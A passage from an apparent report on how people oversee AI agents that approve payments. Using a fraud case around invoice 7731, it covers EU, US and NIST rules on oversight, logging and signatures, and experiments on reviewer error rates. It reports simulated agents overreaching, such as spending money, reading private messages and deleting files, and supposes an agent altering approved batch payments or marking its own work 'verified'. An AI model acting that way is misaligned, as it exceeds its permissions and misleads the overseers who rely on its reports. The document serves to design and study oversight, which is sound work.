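so the sample includes at least one defective decision about 95% of the time. The same calculation is useful in reverse. If the auditor re-examines 300 decisions and all of them really are sound, she can be fairly confident that the defect rate is below 1%.

Rarer defects need much larger samples. If one decision in a thousand is defective, a sample of 300 has only a 26% chance of including a defect, and the auditor would need to sample about 3,000 decisions for a 95% chance. If she recognises only half the defects she sees, her chance of finding at least one in a sample of 300 at the 1% rate drops from 95% to 78%.

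A random sample is a poor way to find a single large fraud. If the approval of invoice 7731 is the only bad decision among 10,000, a sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including it. It makes more sense to re-examine every decision in the riskiest groups, such as first payments to a new account or approvals of payments that a rule had blocked, and to sample the rest.

The auditor, not the company, should choose the sample. She can first get a signed checkpoint for the log of 90,210 records, then draw 300 random numbers from 0 to 90,209 and ask for those records with their inclusion proofs. The checkpoint has already fixed every record, so the company can't replace an embarrassing one after learning that she has picked it. If the company can't produce a requested record, she should count that as a defect. She should also draw a second sample from the bank's list of payments, because the first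 can't include payments that were never logged.

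## What laws and official guidance require of reviewers and signatures

Even if the record for invoice 7731 passes every check, the insurer can still ask whether the controller was qualified to approve the payment and how much weight a court would give her signature. Different laws cover these two questions, and most predate today's AI agents.

| Text | Whom it binds | Does it mention AI agents? |
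|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 | Companies that supply or use high-risk AI systems, from December 2027 at the earliest | No, but the Act's definition of an AI system covers them |
| NIST's 2026 posts on agent identity | Nobody | Yes |
| EU eIDAS Regulation | Courts, public bodies and signature providers in the EU | No |
| US ESIGN Act | Courts and the parties to most commercial transactions | It covers "electronic agents" |
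| US Federal Rules of Evidence | Federal courts | No |
| US rule 21 CFR Part 11 | Companies that keep electronic records under the rules of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | No |
| EU payment authentication rule | Banks and other payment providers | No |

None of these texts requires a company to have a person digitally sign what an AI agent is about to do. Some require human oversight, a log, or a link between an approval and a particular payment. A signed approval can help a company show that it has these.

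### Which agents the EU AI Act covers

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it binds companies directly. *Providers* develop an AI system, or have one developed, and put it on the market or into service under their own name. *Deployers* use a system in their work. Both definitions appear in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended Act. A company that builds an accounts-payable agent for its own use is both provider and deployer. The Act also applies to companies outside the EU when someone in the EU uses the system's output.

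The definition of an AI system covers machine-based systems with varying levels of autonomy whose outputs, including decisions, can influence "physical or virtual environments". It doesn't mention agents, but an agent that pays invoices easily fits.

But the Act's rules on human oversight and logs apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) gives education, public administration, hiring, credit scoring and medicine as examples of areas that have them. Paying suppliers isn't on the Act's list, so the Act almost certainly doesn't require anyone to oversee the payment of invoice 7731. If the same company used an agent to reject job applicants, the rules would apply.

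But they don't apply yet. Most were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* says the logging rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. The site's *Article 26* gives the same dates for deployers' duties.

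### What reviewers must be able to do

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which has the text as of 27 July 2026, lists what the provider must enable those people to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
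- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on the system's output automatically or too much;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

A recruiter using the hiring agent would need to be able to put a rejected applicant back on the shortlist and to stop the agent partway through a batch. The stop button should probably also withdraw the agent's permissions, as with the batch of eighty invoices.

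For most high-risk systems, Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require a person to approve each action in advance. Oversight has to match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. A company might let an agent sort applications under human monitoring, but require a person's approval before any rejection goes out. The Act leaves that choice to the provider and deployer, though a regulator could later disagree with it.

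The requirement on automation bias is also modest. The provider has to enable reviewers to remain aware of the bias, which a training session or an on-screen warning might achieve. Experiments can test whether this awareness makes reviewers catch more mistakes.

This makes compliance hard to test. *How to Test for Compliance* describes tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive empirical studies of whether oversight works. With a checklist, an inspector might confirm that the hiring software has a stop button and that each recruiter has completed a course. In an empirical study, researchers might plant mistakes among the agent's decisions and count how many the recruiters correct. A log of signed approvals would help with the checklist but couldn't replace the study, because a 99% approval rate could mean either that the agent was nearly always right or that the recruiters had stopped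 reading its decisions.

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can exempt law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum authorities if they consider the requirement disproportionate.

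Two signatures on the same match wouldn't prove that two people verified it separately, because the second person might have trusted the first instead of checking the match. The software could help by hiding the first decision until the second person has signed.

### What deployers owe their reviewers

Deployers must do more than buy well-designed software. The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out their separate duty to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The 2026 amendments did not change this wording, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows.

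A signed record can give some evidence of a reviewer's authority. EP's directory lists each approver's roles, and the signed context includes the digest of the rule in force. But a recruiter doesn't have much authority if her manager reverses every override she makes. To check, an inspector would need to see what happened after each override as well as who signed it.

Evidence of competence and training has to come from elsewhere, such as course records or tests. The Act doesn't define "support", but it's reasonable to read it as including enough time for each review. A recruiter who gets 200 approval requests in an eight-hour day has at most 2.4 minutes for each. A company that gives her this workload will struggle to argue that she had the support she needed, and the signing times in its own log would be evidence against it.

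Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think it poses a serious risk even when used as instructed, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. A reviewer who keeps overriding the same mistake may be the first to notice such a risk, which is another reason to record why she overrode it.

One rule in Article 26 resembles the emergency approvals that hospitals and system administrators use. Police who use biometric identification to search recorded material for a particular suspect must ask a court or a suitable administrative authority for permission. They may ask up to 48 hours late, and they don't need permission to make an initial identification of a suspect from verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. If the authority refuses, the police must immediately stop using the system for that search and delete the personal data linked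 to it. A company's emergency rule could likewise state in advance what happens if the later reviewer disagrees.

### Does the Act require signed records?

Some vendors of agent software present tamper-evident logs as a way to comply with the AI Act. SupraWall's *Article 12* page, for example, advertises "an immutable record that meets Article 12 standards out-of-the-box". SupraWall doesn't quite claim that the Act requires immutable records, but a customer could easily get that impression.

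Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, and events that help the provider and deployer monitor the system. The article doesn't mention signatures, hashes or protection against later changes.

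For most systems, the article doesn't explicitly require the log to show who approved or overrode anything either. The exception is again remote biometric identification, where the log must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the identity of the people who verified the result. The article doesn't require those people to sign, so recording their names would be enough.

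Article 19 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Neither article mentions tamper evidence, and their wording doesn't support the claim that the Act requires signed or tamper-evident records.

Vendors have a weaker argument based on Articles 12 and 15. Article 12 is meant to ensure traceability appropriate to a system's purpose, and a log that any administrator can secretly rewrite provides little of it. Article 15 also requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter how they work. A regulator might therefore expect some protection for the logs of an agent that rejects job applicants. Signatures could provide it, but access controls and outside backups might also be enough.

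A product also probably can't meet Article 12 unless someone examines the system it is for. As appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* points out, the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. If a hiring agent's log preserves every tool call but omits changes to the agent's ranking criteria, nobody can use it to find out why the agent began to reject a certain group of applicants.

More detail should come from *harmonised standards*, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Following one is voluntary, but once the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The standards bodies have been drafting one on logging, transparency and human oversight. The Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules partly because such standards were delayed. If the published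 standard includes tamper evidence, the vendors' argument will be much stronger.

National authorities can also explain how they read the Act, as Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA) does for Article 14 in its *Human oversight guideline*. Such guidance may influence inspections in Spain, but it can't add a requirement to an EU regulation.

### NIST's warnings about approvals

NIST's guidance on agents is voluntary, and most of it doesn't exist yet. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), NIST proposed a project to show how existing identity standards could work for agents. The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, is still open for comments. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that an executive order of September 2026 requires US federal agencies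 to use for AI.

NIST has published two posts in the meantime. The first, *Back to the Future* (August 2026), draws on the public comments. It warns that giving an agent a person's own login creates gaps in accountability, particularly in fields such as finance that depend on non-repudiation. If the accounts-payable agent logs in as the controller, the bank's records will show her name whether she or the agent sent the payment.

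NIST has a similar concern about agents that run on a user's computer, under the user's account. This matters for EP's class B keys, which are stored in software the approver controls. If the controller runs the agent on her laptop and keeps her approval key in its key store, the agent might be able to sign with that key. A passkey that requires her fingerprint or PIN for each signature is much safer, provided she hasn't given the agent the PIN.

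Agents often need access to new data or tools in the middle of a task, and NIST's post warns that asking the user each time can cause *consent fatigue*. It compares this to an attack in which a criminal who has stolen a password sends the victim repeated login requests until the victim approves one. An agent that asks too often can train people to click "allow" just to keep their work moving. According to NIST, approvals then undermine the accountability and non-repudiation they were supposed to provide.

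The controller's three-hundredth approval of the day is as cryptographically valid as her first, because no one else could have made it without her key. NIST's point is about the decision behind the signature. If the company sends her 300 requests a day, she can credibly say that she approved invoice 7731 without reading it, and the insurer will probably believe her. The company would then have a valid record of a careless approval and would bear some of the blame for it.

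NIST mentions approved "flight plans" as one way to reduce the number of approval requests. The user approves the agent's planned actions before it starts, rather than approving each step. This is close to a standing mandate and has the same drawback: the person who approves the plan may never see the individual payment.

The second post, from 27 October 2026, sets out ten principles for managing agents' identities. According to the summary in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026), each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and as little access as possible for as short a time as possible. People should get involved "when the stakes rise", and the agent's actions should go into a tamper-evident record that it can't alter. NIST recommends such a record, which the AI Act's articles on logging leave out, but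 its advice isn't binding. NIST also acknowledges that current standards and technology can't fully meet all ten principles.

A requirement that the log reveal tampering by the agent is weaker than the insurer's requirement. If the company's administrator can write to the log but the agent can't, the log may satisfy NIST's principle and still be of little help in a dispute with the company.

The August warning and the October principle are compatible as long as someone decides which actions are serious enough to need a person. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026) reports that Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's identity work, made a similar point at a conference. He wanted tighter limits on agents' access without exhausting users with consent requests.

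Officials in the US government don't agree on how much human involvement is realistic. MeriTalk (2026) reported on an October discussion where Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection said a human always has to be in the loop. Rudolf Rojas of the Department of Agriculture questioned whether agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given staff cuts and limited contract support. He preferred to restrict the AI agents' privileges, monitor them continuously and have them report back. If Rojas is right about staffing, a rule that requires approval of every step will mostly produce signatures from people who had no time to review what they signed.

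International advice is similarly broad. In May 2026, Singapore brought together scientists, AI developers and government institutes, and the resulting report on agents lists ten principles for managing risk, including human oversight, traceable identity, auditability and the ability to interrupt an agent. The report is not binding, and it acknowledges that the evidence is much stronger for some principles than for others.

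### Signatures in the European Union

The eIDAS Regulation applies in every EU country and covers approvals of any kind, whether or not an AI agent made the proposal. It has three levels of electronic signature:

| Level | What it requires | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Electronic data that a person attaches to other data and uses to sign | A court can't reject it merely because it is electronic or isn't qualified |
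| Advanced | A unique link to a signer it can identify, a key the signer can use under their sole control with high confidence, and a way to detect later changes | The same as basic, although it will usually be better evidence |
| Qualified | An advanced signature made with a certified device and backed by a certificate from a supervised provider | The same as a handwritten signature, throughout the EU |

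A passkey signature in EP arguably meets the conditions for an advanced signature if the directory reliably links the key to the controller. It isn't a qualified signature, because neither the company's directory nor the phone maker's attestation is a qualified certificate.

Only a human can be a signatory under eIDAS, so an AI agent can't sign for itself. A company uses an *electronic seal* instead, which works similarly but shows which organisation the data came from. The signature that NordenSoft's gate puts on its approval records is closer to a seal than to the controller's signature, even though they contain her name.

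Schrock treats a signature as the operator's own claim if the operator holds the key. eIDAS also allows a qualified provider to keep the key for the signer, as long as the signer controls its use. Outsiders supervise and audit qualified providers, but there may be nobody checking the firm that runs the approval software.

The regulation gives a qualified signature the effect of a handwritten one. It doesn't presume the signature to be genuine, though lawyers and vendors sometimes say the law does. What happens when someone disputes a signature depends largely on national law. In Germany, if a qualified signature passes its checks, the court treats the statement as genuine unless facts raise serious doubt about whether the key's owner made it. The controller couldn't just deny having signed and would have to point to something such as a report that her card was stolen.

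eIDAS does contain explicit presumptions for other services. Courts must presume that a *qualified timestamp* shows the right time and that the data hasn't changed since. If the approval of invoice 7731 has a qualified timestamp from 7 October 2026, anyone who claims that the company created the record in November has to prove the timestamp wrong. Without one, the company may have to prove that its own clock was right. A qualified seal has a similar presumption about the data's integrity and origin.

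In 2024 the EU added *qualified electronic ledgers*, which are logs run by supervised providers. Courts must presume that the records in such a ledger are intact and in the right order. This could suit approval logs well, since much of the insurer's difficulty is that the company can rewrite or reorder its own records. The presumption doesn't cover whether a record was true when it was entered, or payments that were never entered.

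A qualified signature would also help with enrolment, the weakest part of the passkey system. The provider must verify the controller's identity before issuing a certificate. If it gives a thief a certificate in her name, eIDAS presumes that the provider was at fault, and the provider must pay for the damage unless it proves otherwise. The company's IT helpdesk takes on no such liability to the insurer.

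A company probably doesn't need qualified signatures for every supplier payment. They cost more and can take longer, and no general EU rule requires them for internal approvals. They make more sense for the few documents with the largest consequences, such as a standing mandate that lets an agent spend $60,000 a month.

### Signatures in the United States

US federal law doesn't rank signatures in this way. Under the ESIGN Act, which also defines "electronic agent," a court can't reject a signature or contract solely because it is electronic. This rule applies equally to a typed name and a passkey signature.

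Under the Act, a contract is also not invalid merely because software (an "electronic agent") helped form it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that every state except New York has adopted, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew about or reviewed what they did.

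A company may be bound by an order its AI agent placed with a supplier, even if the company's own rules required the controller's approval and nobody asked her. The missing approval would show that the company had broken its own rule. This might help the company if the supplier knew about the rule, but it wouldn't automatically cancel the order. Whether the agent's action counts as the company's would depend partly on the law of delegation, which, according to Biometric Update's conference coverage, courts and legislators developed for human representatives such as estate agents.

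The state law also attributes an electronic signature to a person if it was that person's act, which anyone may show "in any manner", including by showing how well a security procedure works. The company could explain that the controller's key was in her phone, that the phone required her fingerprint or PIN, and that the directory had two countersignatures. The controller could reply with evidence that a colleague knew the PIN.

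ESIGN mostly doesn't cover bank transfers. The states' Uniform Commercial Code governs business transfers like the payment of invoice 7731. Under the code, the company can bear the loss from an unauthorised payment if it and the bank had agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank followed it in good faith. The company can sometimes avoid that loss by proving that the thief didn't get in through the company's own people or systems. The company's agreement with the bank should require the controller's approval, because otherwise the bank can accept a correctly authenticated order from the agent without asking for her signature.

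If a dispute reaches federal court, the company has to *authenticate* the approval record before the jury may consider it. Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the record is what the company claims. An engineer could testify about how the approval system works and show that it produces accurate results.

Since 2017, the company has often been able to avoid calling that engineer to testify. Under Rule 902(13), a qualified person can instead certify in writing that an electronic process or system produced the record and gives accurate results. Rule 902(14) allows the same for copied data if a process of digital identification confirms the copy, which usually means comparing hashes. The company must give the other side notice and a chance to inspect the material.

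The unsigned row in the workflow tool could also meet this low bar if an administrator explained how the database worked and the court found no other reason to exclude it. A digital signature therefore matters more for persuading the jury than for getting the record admitted. The certificate under Rule 902 doesn't establish that the approval was informed or even that the controller made it, and she can still testify that she never saw the invoice.

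### Signed records under FDA rules

The FDA is much more specific about signatures. Its 1997 rule, 21 CFR Part 11, sets requirements for electronic records that companies keep under other FDA rules, such as a drug manufacturer's production records. It wouldn't cover invoice 7731. The rule doesn't mention AI agents, but it could apply if an agent compiled the records for a batch of tablets and proposed releasing the batch, because another FDA rule requires the manufacturer's quality control unit to review and approve those records before release.

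Each signed record must show the signer's printed name, the date and time of signing, and what the signature means, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship. The meaning is useful, but many approval tools leave it out. A chemist who signs as the author of a test result hasn't approved the batch, even if her signature appears on the same page as the quality manager's.

The company must link the signature to its record so that nobody can remove or copy it by ordinary means to falsify another record. It must verify each person's identity before giving them a signature, and it may not reassign that signature. A signature that doesn't use biometrics needs at least two components, such as a user name and a password. Someone who signs several records in one continuous session needs both for the first signature but only one for the rest. This is convenient, but it would also let a tired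 manager approve forty batches in a row by entering only a password for each one after the first.

Part 11 also requires secure, computer-generated audit trails with the time of every entry that creates, changes or deletes a record. Changes may not obscure earlier entries. If an agent records a batch's yield as 98% and the quality manager corrects it to 89%, both figures must remain readable. The FDA relaxed its enforcement of the audit trail requirement in 2003, but manufacturers must still follow other FDA rules that require them to document changes.

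None of this requires public-key cryptography. A user name and password can satisfy Part 11 in a *closed system*, where the people responsible for the records also control access to the system. For open systems, the rule suggests digital signatures as one of several additional measures. EP's signatures would protect the content better than a password, but an EP record contains an identifier for the approver, not necessarily a printed name. A drug manufacturer would have to add the name and the meaning of the signature to the version that people read.

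### The European payment rule

The European rule on payment authentication is the closest of these laws to EP's way of approving a payment. It consists of the EU's 2015 payment services directive and a more detailed 2018 regulation, and it binds banks and other payment providers. When a customer starts an electronic payment remotely, the provider must normally authenticate them with at least two independent elements, such as a phone and a PIN. It must also *dynamically link* the authentication to a specific amount and payee.

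If the company had its account with an EU bank, the rule would require the bank to show the controller the amount and payee for invoice 7731. When she authenticated, the system would generate a code specific to both. The bank could accept the code only once, and only for the payment she agreed to. If the agent changed the amount to 84,200 dollars or replaced the payee, the code would become invalid. The bank would also have to protect the information on her screen from tampering, which a passkey alone doesn't do.

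The code doesn't have to be a digital signature that an outsider can check. A bank may instead use a secret it shares with the customer's device, and the insurer then has to trust the bank's account of what happened. The code also doesn't have to cover the invoice number, the company's payment rule or the agent's identity, all of which EP's signed record includes.

Batches have weaker protection because the code only has to be specific to the total amount and the payees. Suppose the controller authenticates the batch of eighty invoices, and the agent then moves 5,000 dollars from one supplier on the list to another. The total and the payees are unchanged, so under the rule's wording the same code could remain valid. A signed approval that covers the digest of the whole batch would make the change detectable.

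One exception lets banks skip this authentication for companies that use dedicated corporate payment systems, if the national authority is satisfied that those systems are at least as secure. A large company whose agent sends payments straight from its accounting software may well use such a system. The controller would then never see a code, and the company would have to rely on its own approval process to connect her decision to the payment.

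Dynamic linking doesn't prevent the email fraud either, because the controller's code will match the thief's account if she believes it is the supplier's. Since October 2025, another EU rule has required banks in the euro area to warn the payer before a euro transfer if the payee's name doesn't match the account number. Such a warning might have made her stop and call the supplier, but companies can opt out of the check when they submit payments in bulk.

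## Experiments on whether reviewers catch errors

Experiments give a rough idea of how many bad proposals a reviewer can be expected to stop, and the results aren't encouraging. Neither the AI Act nor NIST's guidance gives a figure. In the experiment closest to the controller's job, people who had to approve every action stopped about 60% of the actions that went beyond what the AI agent was supposed to do. None of the experiments below had reviewers sign with a private key, so their results apply to signed approvals only by analogy.

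### People supervising AI agents

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) analysed results from 113 US adults who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted the same 18 actions for everyone. Eleven were necessary for its assigned tasks, and the other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond them.

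Thirty-four of the participants had to allow or deny every action. They stopped 59.6% of the overreaching actions and refused 5.9% of the necessary ones, taking about eight seconds per decision.

The first figure may slightly understate how well the participants did, because Yan counts any action outside the assigned tasks as overreach, even if the participant was happy with it. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome. Without that call, the share of overreach stopped rises to 68%. But 12 of the 34 let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet. None of the money or data was real, so the controller might check more carefully with 48,200 dollars of her company's money.

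Reviewers with more time may still miss errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology firm to judge answers from an agent that browses the web. The employees spent nearly four minutes on each answer and could look things up themselves. The published averages imply that they recognised 13 of 24 wrong answers and rejected two of 24 right ones when using the agent's ordinary display.

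In an earlier study in the same series, participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps looked reasonable. In the email fraud, the agent's handling of invoice 7731 could look just as reasonable to the controller.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a much larger experiment on AI recommendations, described in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. The researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan, and earned more if the chosen applicant did well. A third of the participants decided alone. The others saw grades from either a "fair" AI model that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The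 researchers told them which model they had.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair model than the discriminatory one. Those who decided alone tended to favour women. Those who used the fair model showed no such preference, and those who used the discriminatory model discriminated against women, so human oversight didn't remove the model's bias.

The professionals didn't simply obey the AI either. Even when a model graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned significantly more by always following the grades. Gaudeul and colleagues call this *algorithm aversion*, the opposite of automation bias. The experiment has no catch rate like Yan's because participants were choosing between applicants, not looking for mistakes. But it shows that reviewers can override an AI often and still let its main fault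 through, so a high refusal rate doesn't prove careful review.

Laboratory tasks like these also differ from real approvals. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures of success. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), for example, participants watched a recording of an agent and approved its actions by letting the video play. A distracted participant would therefore approve everything, whereas a real approval request expires if the controller ignores it.

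### Automation bias and accountability

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) is the classic demonstration of automation bias. Students carried out a simulated flight while watching a set of gauges, and half of them also had a computer aid that told them when something needed attention. The gauges were always right, and the students knew this, but the aid sometimes made mistakes.

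When the aid did not report a problem, students with the aid responded to the problem 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid made a recommendation that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

If the controller approved a payment to the thief's account, she would be making the mistake of accepting the agent's proposal even though the supplier file contradicts it. She could also miss problems that the agent hasn't marked. If the agent marks some invoices as suspicious, she may check the others less carefully than she would without an agent.

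A signed approval puts the controller's name on the decision, which might help if accountability makes people check. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer errors of both kinds when held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. This is the best evidence that recording who approved what could improve decisions.

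What the controller is accountable for probably matters. If her manager only asks how quickly she clears her queue, having to sign won't give her much reason to open the supplier file. She also needs to expect that somebody will review her decisions, which is another reason to audit a sample of them.

The effect is less certain among professionals. In an earlier study, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) found that telling airline pilots they were accountable made no difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with. The controller is also a professional who already answers for the company's books, so a signature may add little to the responsibility she feels.

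In a randomised experiment reported in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked an AI's attempts to extract greenhouse gas figures from company reports. Bonus payments for good performance had no consistent effect. The best predictor of accuracy was a person's attitude to AI, with sceptics catching errors more reliably than people who liked automation. A company could take this into account when choosing reviewers, though the JRC experiment suggests that too much scepticism also has drawbacks.

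Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000), in *Automation Bias and Errors*, found that teaching people about automation bias reduced the number of wrong recommendations they followed, but didn't help them notice problems the automation had failed to mention. The awareness that the AI Act calls for may therefore make the controller more likely to question a bad payment, but no more likely to notice a problem the system didn't flag.

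Experience alone may not help much either. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine report that people in their experiment did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked. They also mention successes, such as UK child welfare experts who corrected an algorithm's wrong advice.

### When bad proposals are rare

Seven of the 18 actions in Yan's experiment were overreach. A useful accounts-payable agent would be wrong far less often, and people are worse at finding things they seldom see.

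Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) showed in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* that people miss a larger share of the objects they are looking for when those objects rarely appear. Volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures, a task meant to resemble checking luggage by X-ray. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. When tools were rare, they also gave up sooner on pictures that seemed to contain none.

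*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses a similar effect in a task that involves more judgement than searching. Students looked at one white blood cell at a time and decided whether it was cancerous. When one cell in ten was cancerous, they missed 51% of the cancerous cells, even though they knew the proportion in advance.

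These results are only suggestive for approvals, because the tasks differ. A searcher has to find an object somewhere in a picture, and a student judging a cell has only its appearance to go on. The controller can check the account number against the one on file and get a definite answer, and she can also phone the supplier. But a thief tries to make a false invoice look normal, whereas nobody designed the cells to look healthy.

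Some misses in these experiments may also come from hasty button presses. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that people rarely missed rare targets in a similar task if they could correct their last answer. Later work by Wolfe's group found that allowing corrections didn't solve the problem in harder searches. The company could still have the payment service wait a minute after each approval so that the controller can cancel it, since this has little downside.

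Suppose the agent proposes 10,000 payments, 1% of them are wrong, and the controller misses 30% of the wrong ones. The controller refuses 70 wrong payments and approves the other 30, each with a valid signature. The 30% miss rate is an assumption borrowed from Wolfe's experiment, since none of these studies measured the rate for payment approvals.

If she also refuses 5% of the 9,900 sound payments, close to the rate in Yan's experiment, she adds 495 wrong refusals to her 70 correct ones, so only about one in eight of her 565 refusals is correct. Suppliers and colleagues will complain about the wrong refusals, and she may become less willing to refuse anything.

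### Does signing make people more careful?

For several years, research seemed to show that people lie less when they sign an honesty statement at the top of a form, before filling it in, than when they sign at the bottom. Shu, Mazar and colleagues (2012) reported this effect in two laboratory experiments and in data from a car insurer. Customers who signed at the top reported driving about 2,400 more miles per car, even though higher mileage can mean a higher premium. Some government agencies moved the signature line on their forms.

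In 2020, the same researchers and two colleagues published six new experiments with almost 5,800 people in total. One closely repeated an original laboratory experiment, with a much larger sample. Signing first made no difference to honesty in any of the six.

In August 2021, Data Colada, a blog by researchers who check published data, presented strong evidence that someone had fabricated the insurance data. For example, about as many cars had supposedly been driven 40,000 miles as 10,000, but none had been driven more than 50,000. The journal *PNAS* retracted the 2012 paper the following month. In 2023, Data Colada also reported signs that someone had altered data from one of the laboratory experiments.

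There is now no good evidence that moving the signature to the top makes people more honest. The failed replication mainly compared people who signed in different places, so it doesn't show that signing has no effect. It provides little evidence on whether the controller would be more careful with a signature than with a plain "Approve" button.

There is better evidence for promises. Zickfeld and colleagues (2024) tested 21 honesty oaths on 21,506 people who played a game in which they could evade tax for real money. Ten of the oaths raised the share of tax people paid by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, so the wording seems to matter. The medium may matter too, since Chou (2015) reported that people cheated more after signing electronically than by hand.

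All of this research is about lying for personal gain. The controller gains nothing if the thief gets $48,200, and the main danger is that she doesn't look closely enough. The research might be more relevant if the company had her sign a specific statement, such as "I compared this account number with the supplier file", because signing it without comparing them would be a lie and not just a lapse of attention. But after forty invoices she may sign the statement without thinking.

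A direct test wouldn't be difficult. Researchers could have some reviewers click a button and others use a passkey, give both groups the same mix of good and bad proposals, and count the errors each group catches.

### Fewer requests

Few trials have tested better ways to organise approvals. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (September 2026) still lists experiments on the timing and content of approval requests as future work. Two of the remedies below, fewer requests and clearer displays, have been tested with AI agents. The evidence for the others comes from related tasks.

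Yan tested two ways of asking people less often. For one group, an AI model screened the 18 actions and allowed eight automatically. It sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven overreaching actions. Another group wrote four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

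| Group | Requests per person | Total time, including writing rules | Overreaching actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18.0 | 142 seconds | 59.6% |
| AI model screened actions first | 10.0 | 120 seconds | 53.9% |
| Wrote their own rules | 10.9 | 129 seconds | 39.6% |

The group with the AI screen caught slightly less overreach than the group that reviewed every request. It should have caught more if fewer requests left people with more attention for the important ones. This isn't strong evidence against sending fewer requests, because 18 decisions in a couple of minutes probably don't tire anyone, while a controller may well be tired by the three-hundredth request of the day.

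The group that wrote rules did worst, mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Most of the overreaching actions therefore came back to them as requests, and they approved two thirds of those. For private data, a "never" rule would have blocked two overreaching actions and no useful ones, but only ten of the 35 participants chose it.

Yan's experiment can't show why these participants approved so much. Perhaps having written rules made them feel protected. Participants in all three groups reported high control, including those who stopped the least. Yan also added people to the rule-writing group after random assignment had ended, though the result was similar without them.

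When a standing mandate sends payments to a person for review, the protection therefore depends on how well that person checks them. A clause that forbids the agent to change a supplier's bank details works even when the controller is tired.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum workload for each reviewer. If requests exceed it, the company should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. The advice is sensible, but it isn't based on a trial that shows where the limit should be.

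### Clearer displays

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people missed errors in the agent's long list of steps, so they designed a new display. It listed the task's requirements, marked each as met, unknown or contradicted, and highlighted assumptions the agent had made. Clicking on an item showed the relevant screenshot.

The same 12 people used both the old and new displays. With the new display, they took about 230 seconds to recognise a wrong answer, down from 271. But they still recognised only 13 of 24 wrong answers. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77% only because they no longer rejected any right answers.

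Participants who accepted a wrong answer were also more confident in it with the new display, rating their confidence at 4.8 out of 7 on average, up from 3.6 with the old one. The researchers suspect that the green check marks contributed, because the display marked a requirement as met whenever the agent reported that it was. With so few participants, all of these differences are uncertain.

For invoice 7731, a green tick beside "account verified" would be dangerous if the agent added it. Only the payment software should add that tick, based on its own check against the supplier file. This is an inference from the experiment, which didn't test payment approvals.

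### Required reasons

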